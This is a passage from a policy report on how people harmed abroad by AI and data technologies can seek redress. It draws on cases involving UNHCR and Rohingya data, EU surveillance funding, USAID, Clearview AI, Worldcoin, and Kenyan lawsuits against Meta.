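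UNHCR denied breaking its policies. It said staff had asked refugees "separately and expressly" about Myanmar and that those who refused got the same services, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*. It had carried out several risk assessments, though not what it called a "full-fledged" one. It also argued that the lists protected the right to return, because most Rohingya have no papers to prove they come from Myanmar. This argument is serious because a refugee whom Myanmar does not recognise may be unable to go home even when it is safe. But UNHCR could have waited to ask about return until people had their cards.

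Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many refugees understood the question. UNHCR said that the vast majority had consented but did not say how many had refused. That number would be good evidence of whether people felt free to refuse. Some Rohingya protested against the registration in November 2018, partly because they feared forced return, and many of the protesters would probably have refused if they had felt free to. UNHCR conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees.

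### After the 2021 report

Human Rights Watch asked UNHCR to investigate how it had collected the data and urged donor governments to insist on independently supervised risk assessments and yearly data audits. In December 2022 UNHCR adopted its *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*, which protects everyone whose data the agency handles, not only refugees and others in its care, and provides for complaints and requests for redress.

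The policy also created the post of Chief Data Protection Officer and provided for a review committee to hear complaints. UNHCR's *Data protection* says the committee will be independent and impartial "once established", and it is unclear whether it has started work. According to UNHCR, the committee will make recommendations to the High Commissioner, who runs the agency. Even if the committee sided with a refugee, the High Commissioner would still have to accept a finding against the agency. The World Bank's Inspection Panel at least reports to the Bank's board, which ranks above the managers the panel criticises.

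The committee could not have recovered the data in any case, because UNHCR has no power over Myanmar. In April 2025 Myanmar told Bangladesh that 180,000 of the 800,000 people on lists from 2018 to 2020 were eligible to return. It was still checking the names and photographs of another 70,000, as BSS's *Myanmar starts confirming Rohingyas' eligibility for return with first list of 180,000* (2025) reports. In early 2021 it had cleared 42,000. *Myanmar confirms 180,000 Rohingya refugees eligible for return, says Bangladesh* reports that about 70,000 more Rohingya crossed into Bangladesh in 2024, many of them fleeing hunger and violence.

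Refugees who are eligible to return do not have to go. As of 2021, Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to return, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing. The data could still become more dangerous if either government changed its policy, and the refugees cannot take it back.

### European money for surveillance in Africa

UNHCR collected the Rohingya data itself, but government donors more often pay for equipment that another state then uses. The European Union did this through its Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, set up in 2015 to address the causes of irregular migration and managed by the European Commission. The fund's projects in 26 countries included biometric population databases and border control equipment. One project gave the authorities in Niger drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies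 nearby mobile phones. Campaigners said Niger was cracking down on activists at the time.

In October 2021 six organisations, including Privacy International and Access Now, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have assessed human rights risks before approving such projects. An activist living in Niger could not normally have complained alone, because the Ombudsman takes complaints only from EU citizens and people or organisations based in the EU.

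The Commission replied that no rule required a prior assessment, that it considered human rights throughout, and that the main responsibility lay with the partner governments. It said it could suspend funding if those governments violated rights, but it had also told one of the complainants that it had no mandate to monitor how a country used its tools after a project ended. Suspending funding is therefore a weak safeguard for surveillance equipment, because much of the risk begins after delivery, when the Commission no longer monitors its use and has no more money to withhold.

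The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, dated 28 November 2022, upheld much of the complaint. The inquiry team reviewed documents on 20 projects. Documents for only three projects identified a specific risk to human rights and proposed measures against it, while most concentrated on logistics. The committee that approved projects sometimes had as little as five working days to study a proposal, and the team found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned. The Ombudsman also doubted that the Commission could suspend funding for projects that transferred technology.

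The Ombudsman suggested that the Commission's guidelines require a human rights assessment for every future trust fund project, as a separate document or a distinct section of the proposal. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to comply, and it is unclear whether the Commission changed its guidelines. One of the complainants, Homo Digitalis, said in Privacy International's *EU watchdog finds European Commission failed to protect human rights* that revised templates could not by themselves provide accountability for violations.

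In 2024 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on her own initiative into how the European Commission would guarantee respect for human rights under an agreement with Tunisia, because the Commission's earlier answers had left several points unclear. Neither this inquiry nor the one decided in 2022 offered a remedy to anyone under surveillance, and the 2022 decision expressly left aside whether the EU should have handed over the equipment at all.

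### The American complaints office that closed before it opened

The United States came closer than the EU to giving people abroad a complaints office of their own. The need had become obvious in Haiti, where nearly 4,000 people lost their farmland in 2011 to an industrial park funded in part by the Inter-American Development Bank and USAID, the American government's aid agency. The farmers took their case to the Bank's complaints office in 2017, and by December 2018 they had an agreement with the Bank and the Haitian government that promised replacement land and help with livelihoods. USAID had paid for the park's power plant, whose pollution worried many families, but it had no complaints office, according to Accountability Counsel's *United States*.

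Devex's *The 2-year wait for a way to complain about USAID projects* reported that some government donors, including the French development agency and several Japanese ones, had complaints procedures, but many large donors did not. In the budget for 2021, Congress told USAID to plan a complaints procedure within 90 days. Day's *U.S. Congress Requires USAID to Create an Accountability Mechanism* quotes the instruction, which covered actual and possible harm from anything USAID funded.

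Building the office took four years. USAID (2024) told Congress that it had drafted procedures and tested them on three old complaints, and that it planned a public launch that autumn. Binding rules for the organisations that carried out its projects would take another two to three years. In November, USAID's *Agency Information Collection Activities Comment Request* (2024) sought public comment on a complaint form that offered complainants a neutral mediator, a review of how USAID's own policies had allowed the harm, or both. The agency expected about 20 complaints a year, although it worked in more than 100 countries.

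The launch of USAID's complaints office had slipped to early 2025, according to PubKGroup's *USAID Will Roll Out Accountability Mechanism for USAID Projects in Early 2025*. The comment period ended on 24 January 2025. Late that month the US government ordered USAID projects worldwide to stop work. It then cancelled more than 80 percent of them and dismantled the agency on 1 July. The complaints office apparently never took a case.

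The State Department and the Department of Agriculture now run much of USAID's surviving work. Clesceri, Abellard and colleagues (2026), in *USAID's ESIA Legacy and Looking Forward*, found no public environmental or social safeguards at either department. They are former USAID safeguard specialists, so they have a stake in what they built, but there is other evidence of weak oversight. In March 2026 an official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that the State Department had left the office's questions about managing foreign aid unanswered for nearly eight months, according to Devex's *Watchdog*.

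The US government's development lender, the International Development Finance Corporation, has a complaints office because Congress requires one. But the lender declined to extend the director's term, which left the office with no staff, according to Mongabay's *US development bank left without oversight after watchdog let go*. Legally requiring a complaints office evidently does little if the funder can leave it unstaffed.

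### Foundations and companies that donate AI

Private funders do not have immunity, so a harmed patient can at least try to sue them. But no legislature is likely to order a foundation to open a complaints office, the way Congress ordered USAID to. A foundation answers mainly to its trustees and to the authorities that oversee charities, and a patient in another country has no vote or representative in either.

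In 2026 the Gates Foundation, a large American charity, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a programme to bring AI to African clinics. A company that donates its own technology is both funder and developer, which has the advantage that it can correct the faults it hears about. But a foundation is less likely to move its money to a competing supplier when its current supplier is also its partner. The company also has a commercial interest in the results, because a successful trial in a thousand clinics is good publicity.

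Three things would allow a patient or an outside researcher to hold such a programme to account: a complaints channel that accepts messages in local languages from people who do not use the software, a written duty to report deaths and serious injuries to a named recipient, and an evaluation plan that is published before the results and defines what would count as failure. It is unclear whether the Gates and OpenAI programme has any of these in public form.

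An evaluation plan can easily miss dangerous errors. Suppose 1 in 100 patients whom an assistant sends home is dangerously ill. If researchers phone 100 of those patients a few days later, they have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no such case. If they phone 300, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A plan that only counts consultations or asks nurses whether they like the tool would miss the error.

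### The funders' case

One of funders' main arguments against being held liable is that it would deter aid. The IFC told the U.S. Supreme Court that narrower immunity would make its work more expensive and bring a flood of foreign claims into American courts. The court thought these fears were exaggerated, partly because states can write broader immunity into an organisation's founding treaty.

A better version of the argument applies to any funder that gives a product away. Suppose a triage assistant prevents 50 deaths a year and causes 5. A company that sells the assistant can pay damages for the 5 deaths out of its sales income. A foundation that donates it has no such income, so it might reasonably withdraw the assistant if it had to pay, and 45 more people would die each year. This is a good reason not to make donors pay full damages for every error, but a much weaker reason to excuse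 them from looking for errors and answering complaints, which costs little by comparison.

USAID's history is a partial test of whether binding rules stop a funder from giving aid. In 1975 unsafe use of the pesticide malathion killed five people on a USAID-funded project in Pakistan. American campaign groups sued the agency, and the settlement led to binding environmental rules that required it to check projects in advance, as Clesceri, Stoughton and colleagues (2026) recount in the slides for the same conference session. Many people involved in the projects saw the rules as a burden, but USAID went on to be the largest donor in the world. The case provides little evidence about damages, because the lawsuit produced a set of rules.

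The funders also argue that the recipient government is the proper authority. This argument is strongest in the Gujarat case, where the company and the plant were both in India and Indian authorities had power over them. A donor can also fairly say, as the Commission did, that it cannot make another country adopt European data protection law. The argument holds only partly in the triage case, because Nigeria has power over its clinics but not over the Californian company.

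The argument fails for the Rohingya and the activists in Niger. The Rohingya had fled the government that received their data, and the government that sent it was not their own. In Niger, the government used the equipment and, according to the campaigners, was the threat, so someone spied on with a donated phone interceptor would have had to complain to the authorities that operated it. In such cases, the donor's decision to hand over the tool may be the only one that an independent body can examine.

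A complaints office can also involve the recipient government. The Haitian government took part in the talks that the Inter-American Development Bank's office arranged, and was a party to the agreement that promised the farmers new land.

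## Regulators acting against companies based abroad

People who get no answer from a funder can still ask a regulator in their own country to act against the developer. The likeliest one is the data protection authority, because far more countries have a data protection law than an AI law. Four things have to happen before a regulator changes what a foreign company does:

1. The law covers the company, even though the company is in another country.
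2. The regulator notifies the company of the accusation and gives it a chance to reply.
3. The regulator decides the case and issues an order, such as a fine or an instruction to delete data.
4. The company obeys, or an authority with power over its property makes it obey.

Legislators can apply a law to companies abroad, and a regulator can send those companies notices and orders from its own country. Making them obey is harder, because the *Lotus* rule bars the regulator's officials from enforcing the law on foreign territory.

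### Whom the GDPR covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and many other countries have copied parts of it. Article 3 sets out whom it covers:

- Article 3(1) covers organisations with an establishment in the EU that process personal data as part of that establishment's work, wherever the processing happens.
- Article 3(2)(a) covers organisations outside the EU if their processing is related to offering goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge.
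- Article 3(2)(b) covers organisations outside the EU if their processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, as far as that behaviour takes place there.

A foreign website offers a service to Europeans only if the company shows that it intends to serve them, for instance by quoting prices in euros. It is not enough that Europeans can open the site.

Article 3(2) would not help the patients in the triage case, because they are in Nigeria. Article 3(1) might, since it protects people of any nationality or residence. If the Dutch foundation received named patient records and decided how to use them, the Dutch data protection authority could investigate the foundation on a Nigerian patient's complaint. If the foundation receives only totals, it holds no personal data, so the GDPR would not apply.

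Nigeria's Data Protection Act is broader than Article 3(2) of the GDPR because it can cover a foreign company that neither offers anything to people in Nigeria nor monitors them. It therefore also covers more companies that the regulator cannot reach.

### Clearview AI in the British courts

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells a search engine for faces. Its programs copy photographs from public web pages, and a machine-learning model turns each face into a list of numbers, so that similar faces get similar numbers. A client uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 pictures of similar faces, with links to their source pages. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) puts the database at more than 20 billion images in October 2022.

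The clients are mainly police and security agencies. When the British case began, they were in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico, the Dominican Republic and elsewhere. A woman in Leeds with no connection to Panama or the United States could therefore appear in a search that Panamanian police run on the American company's system.

Campaign groups filed complaints about Clearview in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK on the same day in May 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported. On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection authority, fined the company £7,552,800. He also ordered it to stop collecting British residents' images and to delete those it had.

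Clearview appealed, arguing that British law did not cover it because it had no office in the UK and sold only to foreign agencies. A few British clients had made 721 searches during a trial of the service between June 2019 and March 2020, but the trial had ended.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commissioner, reversed his action against Clearview, ruling that he had no power to take it. The tribunal still agreed with much of his argument. It found that Clearview's clients monitor people's behaviour, because search results can show where people live, whom they know, what they do for a living and whether the police have arrested them. It also found that Clearview's own work is closely connected with that monitoring. The tribunal reasoned that if the law covered only those who do the monitoring, a company could escape it by leaving the monitoring to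 somebody else.

Clearview won on a different point. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the UK kept this exclusion in substance when it left the EU. The tribunal held that policing by foreign states is such an activity, and that the law therefore does not apply to a company serving foreign police either.

The Commissioner got permission to appeal in January 2025, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, and won in October. The Upper Tribunal held that the exclusion covers only matters that EU member states kept for themselves when they gave powers to the EU. The judges found no authority for extending foreign states' immunity under international law to an independent company that sells them a service commercially.

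The Upper Tribunal also interpreted monitoring more broadly than the lower tribunal had. A camera that records a hotel lobby monitors the guests even if nobody watches the recording, because someone might want to watch it later. By that reasoning, collecting and sorting images of faces for later searches can itself be monitoring.

Clearview's strongest objection was that British courts normally presume a statute does not apply to foreigners abroad, partly because it would be futile to regulate people whom the state cannot reach. Its lawyer conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words "related to", but argued for the narrowest possible reading. The judges refused because the GDPR expressly states that it applies abroad.

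The ruling matters for other AI systems because it covers a developer whose clients carry out the harmful activity. A company that builds a scoring tool could come under the law of the country where the people being scored live, even if a foreign client does the scoring, provided the tool is used to monitor their behaviour. The ruling is British, however, and does not bind courts in the EU.

**The current appeal.** On 19 December 2025 the Commissioner's office announced that Clearview had permission to appeal, in an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19 to 21 October 2026. As Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains from the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner, Clearview makes three claims:

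- It does not monitor anyone's behaviour itself.
- Its processing is not "related to" its clients' monitoring.
- The law exempts its processing because it serves foreign states.

According to Privacy International, Clearview loses if the court finds that the company itself monitors people. Otherwise, Clearview has to win on one of the other two claims. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

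The case will not be over even if Clearview loses, because the Upper Tribunal decided only that the Commissioner had power to act and sent the rest of the appeal back to the First-tier Tribunal. Clearview can argue there that it broke no rule or that the penalty is disproportionate. The company argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

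British law does not let the Commissioner collect a fine until all appeals have ended, so Clearview has not had to pay in the more than four and a half years since it was fined. Even if the Commissioner wins every remaining appeal, he will still have to find assets to collect from, and American courts generally do not enforce another country's fines.

### Unpaid fines in the rest of Europe

Authorities elsewhere in Europe ruled against Clearview more quickly, but with no more effect. They acted separately because the GDPR's single lead regulator system applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU.

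| Country | Decision | Penalty | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | early 2022 | €20 million | no sign of payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million (about €9 million) | under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | not collected as of September 2024 |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | not collected as of September 2024 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for not complying | no sign of payment |

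The fines from the four EU countries add up to €95.7 million. noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that filed some of the original complaints, says Clearview challenged none of the fines and ignored the authorities. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports that the French and Greek authorities had failed to make the company pay.

The French case shows how little a company in this position loses by not responding. The French authority sent Clearview a report of the alleged breaches in July 2022 and received no written reply (CNIL, 2022). It held a hearing on 13 October and imposed the fine four days later. *France's DPA fines Clearview AI €5.2 million* (Privacy Laws & Business) reports that the order gave Clearview two months to stop processing the data of people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had, after which it would owe €100,000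 a day. Clearview sent no evidence that it had complied, so the authority added a penalty of €5.2 million for 52 days.

The Dutch authority regarded Clearview's conduct after the other sanctions as a sign of deliberate intent, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Clearview filed no objection and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable" and told reporters that the company had no office or customers in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

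Clearview does not appear to have deleted Europeans' images in response to these orders. The company says its database has grown to more than 60 billion photographs.

Fines can also go unpaid because of appeals, even when a company has a local presence. Ireland regulates many of the largest American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies can appeal first. These companies will probably have to pay whatever survives the appeals because they have offices, staff and revenue in Ireland, whereas Clearview has nothing comparable in France.

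Clearview would also find it hard to comply fully. After a legal settlement in Illinois in May 2022, it blocked photographs located in that state from searches and stopped processing new ones that it could link to Illinois. It could do something similar for France or the UK, but only about 2 percent of its images carried location data when it checked in January 2022, and a photograph alone does not show where the person in it lives. Clearview could also remove people who sent it a picture of themselves, as it once offered to do for British residents, but they would first have to know about the database.

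### Pursuing clients and executives

Regulators can still act against people and organisations within their reach. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports that the Dutch authority's chairman said using Clearview is illegal. A Dutch police force or company that bought the service would therefore risk a penalty that the authority could collect. This probably helps to keep Clearview out of the European market, but it doesn't affect searches by police in Panama.

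The authority also said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. Convicted executives could face prison if they travelled to Europe. It is unclear whether Austrian prosecutors have opened a case, and an executive who avoids Europe would face little immediate risk. Still, the threat of prison matters more to a wealthy person than a fine the company never intends to pay.

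### Worldcoin in Kenya

Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began signing up Kenyans on a large scale in July 2023. Its operator, the American and German company Tools for Humanity, scanned people's irises with a device known as the Orb to produce a code meant to prove that each user was a unique human. In return, people received 25 tokens worth roughly 8,000 shillings, a little over 50 dollars, and thousands queued at a Nairobi conference centre.

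The government suspended the scheme in early August 2023, within days of the launch, and police raided a warehouse in Nairobi and took equipment. In June 2024 the police confirmed that the chief prosecutor had told them to close the criminal investigation, as Nairobi Law Monthly reports, and Tools for Humanity said it hoped to start signing people up again.

Civil society groups, including the constitutional rights organisation Katiba Institute, took the matter to court. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court found that Worldcoin had broken the law by failing to assess data protection risks beforehand and failing to register as required. The court was also concerned that offering people money had made their consent less than free. It ordered the company to permanently delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days, under the regulator's supervision, and banned further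 collection until the company met the legal requirements.

The regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026. That was 253 days after the court's deadline, although the company may have deleted the data earlier.

The regulator's statement, as the Kenyan press quoted it, does not explain how officials verified the deletion, mention any server inspection or independent audit, or list what the company erased. Nairobi Law Monthly's version omits a verb, so it reads that the company "has all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". The newspaper evidently meant "has deleted", since the rest of the article reports the deletion as a fact. The Katiba Institute welcomed the news, according to The Star's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*, and neither publication names anyone who disputes that the data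 was deleted.

The confirmation is reasonable evidence that the company obeyed, but it is weaker than a published audit would be. A regulator in Nairobi cannot easily establish that no copy remains on a server in another country. Nairobi Law Monthly also reports that the project's identification codes are stored on a decentralised blockchain, a record that many computers share and nobody can easily erase. If that is accurate, deleting the iris images would not be enough, and an inspector would also have to check what happened to the codes.

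The people whose irises the company scanned have apparently received no compensation, but the court's order protected them from future use of their data, which is more than any Clearview decision has achieved in Europe.

### Why Kenya had more power over the company

Worldcoin needed to be in Kenya to collect its data. It brought in Orbs, rented space and paid local people to run the sign-ups, so police could seize the equipment and question the staff. A Kenyan judge could also punish anyone in the country who defied her order. Clearview collected images of British faces from New York, and didn't need to send anyone to the UK or keep equipment there that the Commissioner could impound.

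The Kenyan authorities also had leverage through registration, because a company that processes personal data in Kenya generally has to register with the regulator. The court could therefore make any new sign-ups depend on compliance. British authorities lacked this leverage over Clearview, which did not need a British licence to copy photographs from public websites.

Tools for Humanity also wanted to return to Kenya. Its business depends on signing up people in many countries, and refusing to delete the Kenyan data would have meant giving up that market and alarming regulators elsewhere. Clearview had already ended its British trial and says it has no customers in the EU, so it has little to lose there by refusing to comply.

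How much obeying would harm each company probably mattered as much as any of this. Worldcoin knew which scans came from Kenya because its own devices had made them there, and it could delete them without damaging the rest of its database. Clearview cannot tell which faces in its database belong to British people, and fears that deletion could put it out of business. A company in that position might resist even if it had a London office, though it would find it harder to avoid paying fines.

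Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, and the companies may also differ in how readily they obey regulators in general. Worldcoin stopped scanning in Spain in 2024 after the Spanish authority ordered it to, and it failed to get the order lifted in court. This could be because Worldcoin had a physical presence there, in the form of its Orbs, but it could equally be because it is a more cautious company.

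The triage company falls between the two. The assistant runs in Nigerian clinics, so the company could identify those patients' records and delete them, and Nigeria could order the clinics to stop using it. But if the clinics own the tablets, the company has no equipment in the country. It may also have little wish to stay, since the clinics pay nothing. Losing the foundation's grant would matter more to the company, so the regulator might achieve more by writing to the foundation as well.

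### A required local representative

Some laws require companies based abroad to appoint a local representative. Article 27 of the GDPR applies this to most companies that Article 3(2) covers, so that regulators and the public have someone in the EU to contact. Exceptions include occasional processing that carries little risk.

A representative is useful when a company is willing to cooperate. In March 2023 OpenAI had no office in the EU but had a representative there. The Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it in late April after adding an explanation of how it uses personal data, a form for objecting to that use and an age check. The authority could send its order to the representative, but the prospect of returning to the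 Italian market probably did more to secure OpenAI's cooperation.

Clearview never appointed a representative. The Dutch authority found that this breached the GDPR, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, but the finding did not give the authority an address or bank account to enforce against. Victims cannot sue a representative in the company's place either. In 2021 the High Court in London dismissed such a claim because the GDPR does not make a representative liable for the company's breaches.

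South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large AI companies without an address in the country to appoint a domestic agent, who handles matters such as safety reports to the government. A company counts as large if, for example, its annual revenue is at least one trillion won. The maximum fine for not appointing an agent is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), or 0.003 percent of that revenue, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The requirement is too new to have a record, but South Korea's data protection law has long had a similar one.

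### App stores and blocking

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, appointed a Korean agent under Korea's data protection law in February 2025, after its chatbot became popular and the Korean regulator began asking questions. The company admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads from the Korean app stores on the regulator's recommendation. The regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. The app returned on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

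Removing an app works partly because Apple and Google run the main stores and have offices and income in most large markets, so a regulator can put pressure on them even if it has no power over the developer. But removal stops only new downloads. People who already had DeepSeek's app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Removal would also have had no effect on Clearview, whose clients sign up directly with the company, or on an assistant that a foundation has already installed in clinics.

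A state can instead order internet providers to block a service. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after X, the social network that hosts Grok, promised or introduced safeguards. The two governments got this result quickly, although they had no power over xAI's offices in the United States. But users could get round the blocks with software that disguises their location, and the blocks did not remove images that people had already made and shared.

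Both measures also take the service away from people it helps. That may be acceptable for a chatbot with many competitors, but blocking the triage assistant could cause more deaths than it prevented, because a clinic without a doctor may have no substitute. A regulator would do better to demand a correction first and keep the block as a threat, but this works only if the company values access to the country's clinics.

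### Cooperation between authorities

Authorities can share the work of an investigation. The French decision on Clearview drew on information from other European authorities, public sources and complaints, so the French did not need the company's help to establish how its system worked. An authority with few technical staff could benefit even more from evidence that another has gathered.

The British and Australian authorities investigated Clearview jointly from July 2020. In October 2021 the Australian authority found that the company had broken Australian law and ordered it to stop collecting images in Australia and to delete those it had. The British authority fined the company seven months later. Each authority still had to issue its own order under its own law, and the joint investigation gave neither of them any power in New York, where the company is based. In August 2024 the Australian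 authority announced that it would not pursue Clearview further, although it had not established that the company had deleted any images.

Cooperation could solve the enforcement problem only if it included the authorities in the company's own country. A 2006 American law allows the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to share evidence with foreign regulators and gather it for them if the conduct resembles something that American law also prohibits. Nigeria's regulator could use this law to request the triage company's records, which it cannot obtain with a Nigerian warrant. The Commission could refuse, and even if it agreed, it would help with evidence but would not collect Nigeria's fine.

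## Suing a foreign developer in the region of the harm: the Kenyan cases against Meta

A regulator's fine goes to the state, so people harmed by a foreign company usually have to sue to get compensation, either in the company's own country or in a court closer to home. Plaintiffs are trying the second option in three Kenyan lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook. In two, workers who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi are suing over their working conditions and dismissal. In the other, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation say that Facebook's algorithm spread calls for violence in Ethiopia. The parties have spent years arguing about whether a Kenyan court may hear these cases.

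### What a court decides before it hears the case

Suppose the family of the child who died in Kano sues the Californian triage company in Nigeria. The details differ between countries, but a court normally has to settle three things before it looks at the death:

- **A sufficient link.** The company must do business in the country, or the wrongful act or the harm must have happened there. This should be easy for the family, since the clinics used the assistant on patients in Nigeria.
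- **Valid notice.** The claimants must deliver the court papers to the company in a way the law accepts. If it has no local office, courts in the English tradition often require claimants to get permission to send the papers abroad. In Kenya the rule is Order 5, rule 21 of the Civil Procedure Rules.
- **No better court elsewhere.** Courts in the English tradition can decline a case that another country's court is clearly better placed to hear. They consider where the witnesses and documents are and which law applies. The nurse and the clinic's records are in Nigeria, but the engineers and the model are in California.

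A company can contest each of these points, and appeal if it loses.

### The content moderators

Facebook uses both software and human reviewers, known as content moderators, to find posts that break its rules. The outsourcing company Sama ran Meta's first review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi. In May 2022, Daniel Motaung, a South African who worked there, sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists Motaung's allegations, including human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support.

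In January 2023 Meta decided to close the centre, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. About 185 moderators filed a second case that March. They alleged that the redundancies were a sham and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people from Sama. The Associated Press article *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts their claim at 1.6 billion dollars, which would be more than 8 million dollars each.

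In both cases, Meta argued that its companies were registered in Delaware and Ireland and did not trade in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not bind them, and that Sama was the moderators' employer. It also argued that a foreign company can trade in Kenya only after complying with Kenyan company law. That argument can't settle the matter, because a company could then avoid being sued by failing to register.

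The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Meta had millions of users in Kenya, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. She cited a 2017 Australian judgment against an American company, which the court found was doing business in Australia because it had many online customers and steady revenue there.

The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases on 20 September 2024. The judges did not settle whether Meta is subject to Kenyan courts, although many people thought they had. According to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), they left three questions of fact for a full trial because they need evidence: whether Meta was present in Kenya, whether it employed the moderators, and whether the alleged violations happened there. The trial court could still find that Meta did no business in Kenya.

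In June 2023 a labour court judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software to do their work. He ordered Sama to keep paying them and ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care. Mediation under a former chief justice failed later that year. Mutemi accused the companies of stalling, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

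The Court of Appeal set the June orders aside on the same day that it let the cases continue. According to Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, the judges objected that the orders had no end date and that the labour court had not heard the companies first. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* adds that the labour court had made final orders at a preliminary stage. That criticism is fair, since the labour court had in effect decided who the employer was before a trial. The moderators could still sue, but they lost the help the June orders had given them in the meantime.

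Neither case appears to have reached a judgment on the merits by late 2026. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, is calling for compensation and stricter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). In a further lawsuit, the claimants are seeking an average of 120 million shillings each, a little under a million dollars (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

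### The killing in Bahir Dar

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war in the northern region of Tigray, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the region's armed movement, and some commenters called him a snake. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down.

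Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. With him were Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International in Kenya and whom Facebook posts had falsely accused of being a Tigrayan agent, and the Katiba Institute, which also brought the Worldcoin case. They make three main allegations:

- Facebook's algorithm, which decides what each user sees, recommended posts that incited violence.
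- Meta failed to remove such posts, even after people reported them.
- Meta protected users in Africa less well than users elsewhere, which was discrimination.

They want Facebook to stop promoting viral hate, employ enough moderators who know the local languages, and pay into a fund for victims. allAfrica's *Kenya* puts the fund at 2.4 billion dollars, while Nothias puts it at 1.6 billion, which is the amount Associated Press reports for the moderators' claim.

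The professor died in Ethiopia, Meta designed the algorithm in the United States, and the claimants sued in Kenya because the Nairobi centre handled posts in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. The Kenyan court has to decide whether it can judge a foreign company over a death abroad. In the triage case, the court and the harm would both be in Nigeria, so if Meareg's link to Kenya is strong enough, the family in Kano should have little trouble showing their link to Nigeria.

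Meta asked the High Court to strike out the claim. It argued that:

- the events happened in Ethiopia, and the Kenyan constitution does not apply there;
- Meta had no staff or equipment in Kenya, and its contractor had stopped moderating in March 2023;
- a Kenyan court could not put into effect an order to change the algorithm;
- the dispute was really about a contract, Facebook's terms of service, which sends disputes to courts in California.

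The claimants replied that moderators in Nairobi had made the decisions about the posts, that the algorithm also recommended inciting posts to people in Kenya, and that Meta sold advertising there. They denied that the dispute was about a contract.

Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the claim on 3 April 2025. In his view, the court could consider what moderators in Kenya had done or failed to do, even if the effects were felt abroad (*Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, Kenya Law, 2025). He added that the two sides disagreed about the facts behind Meta's objection, and he asked the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges to hear the case. His ruling did not settle jurisdiction, because one of the questions he referred to them is whether Kenyan courts have power over digital decisions made in Kenya that harm people elsewhere.

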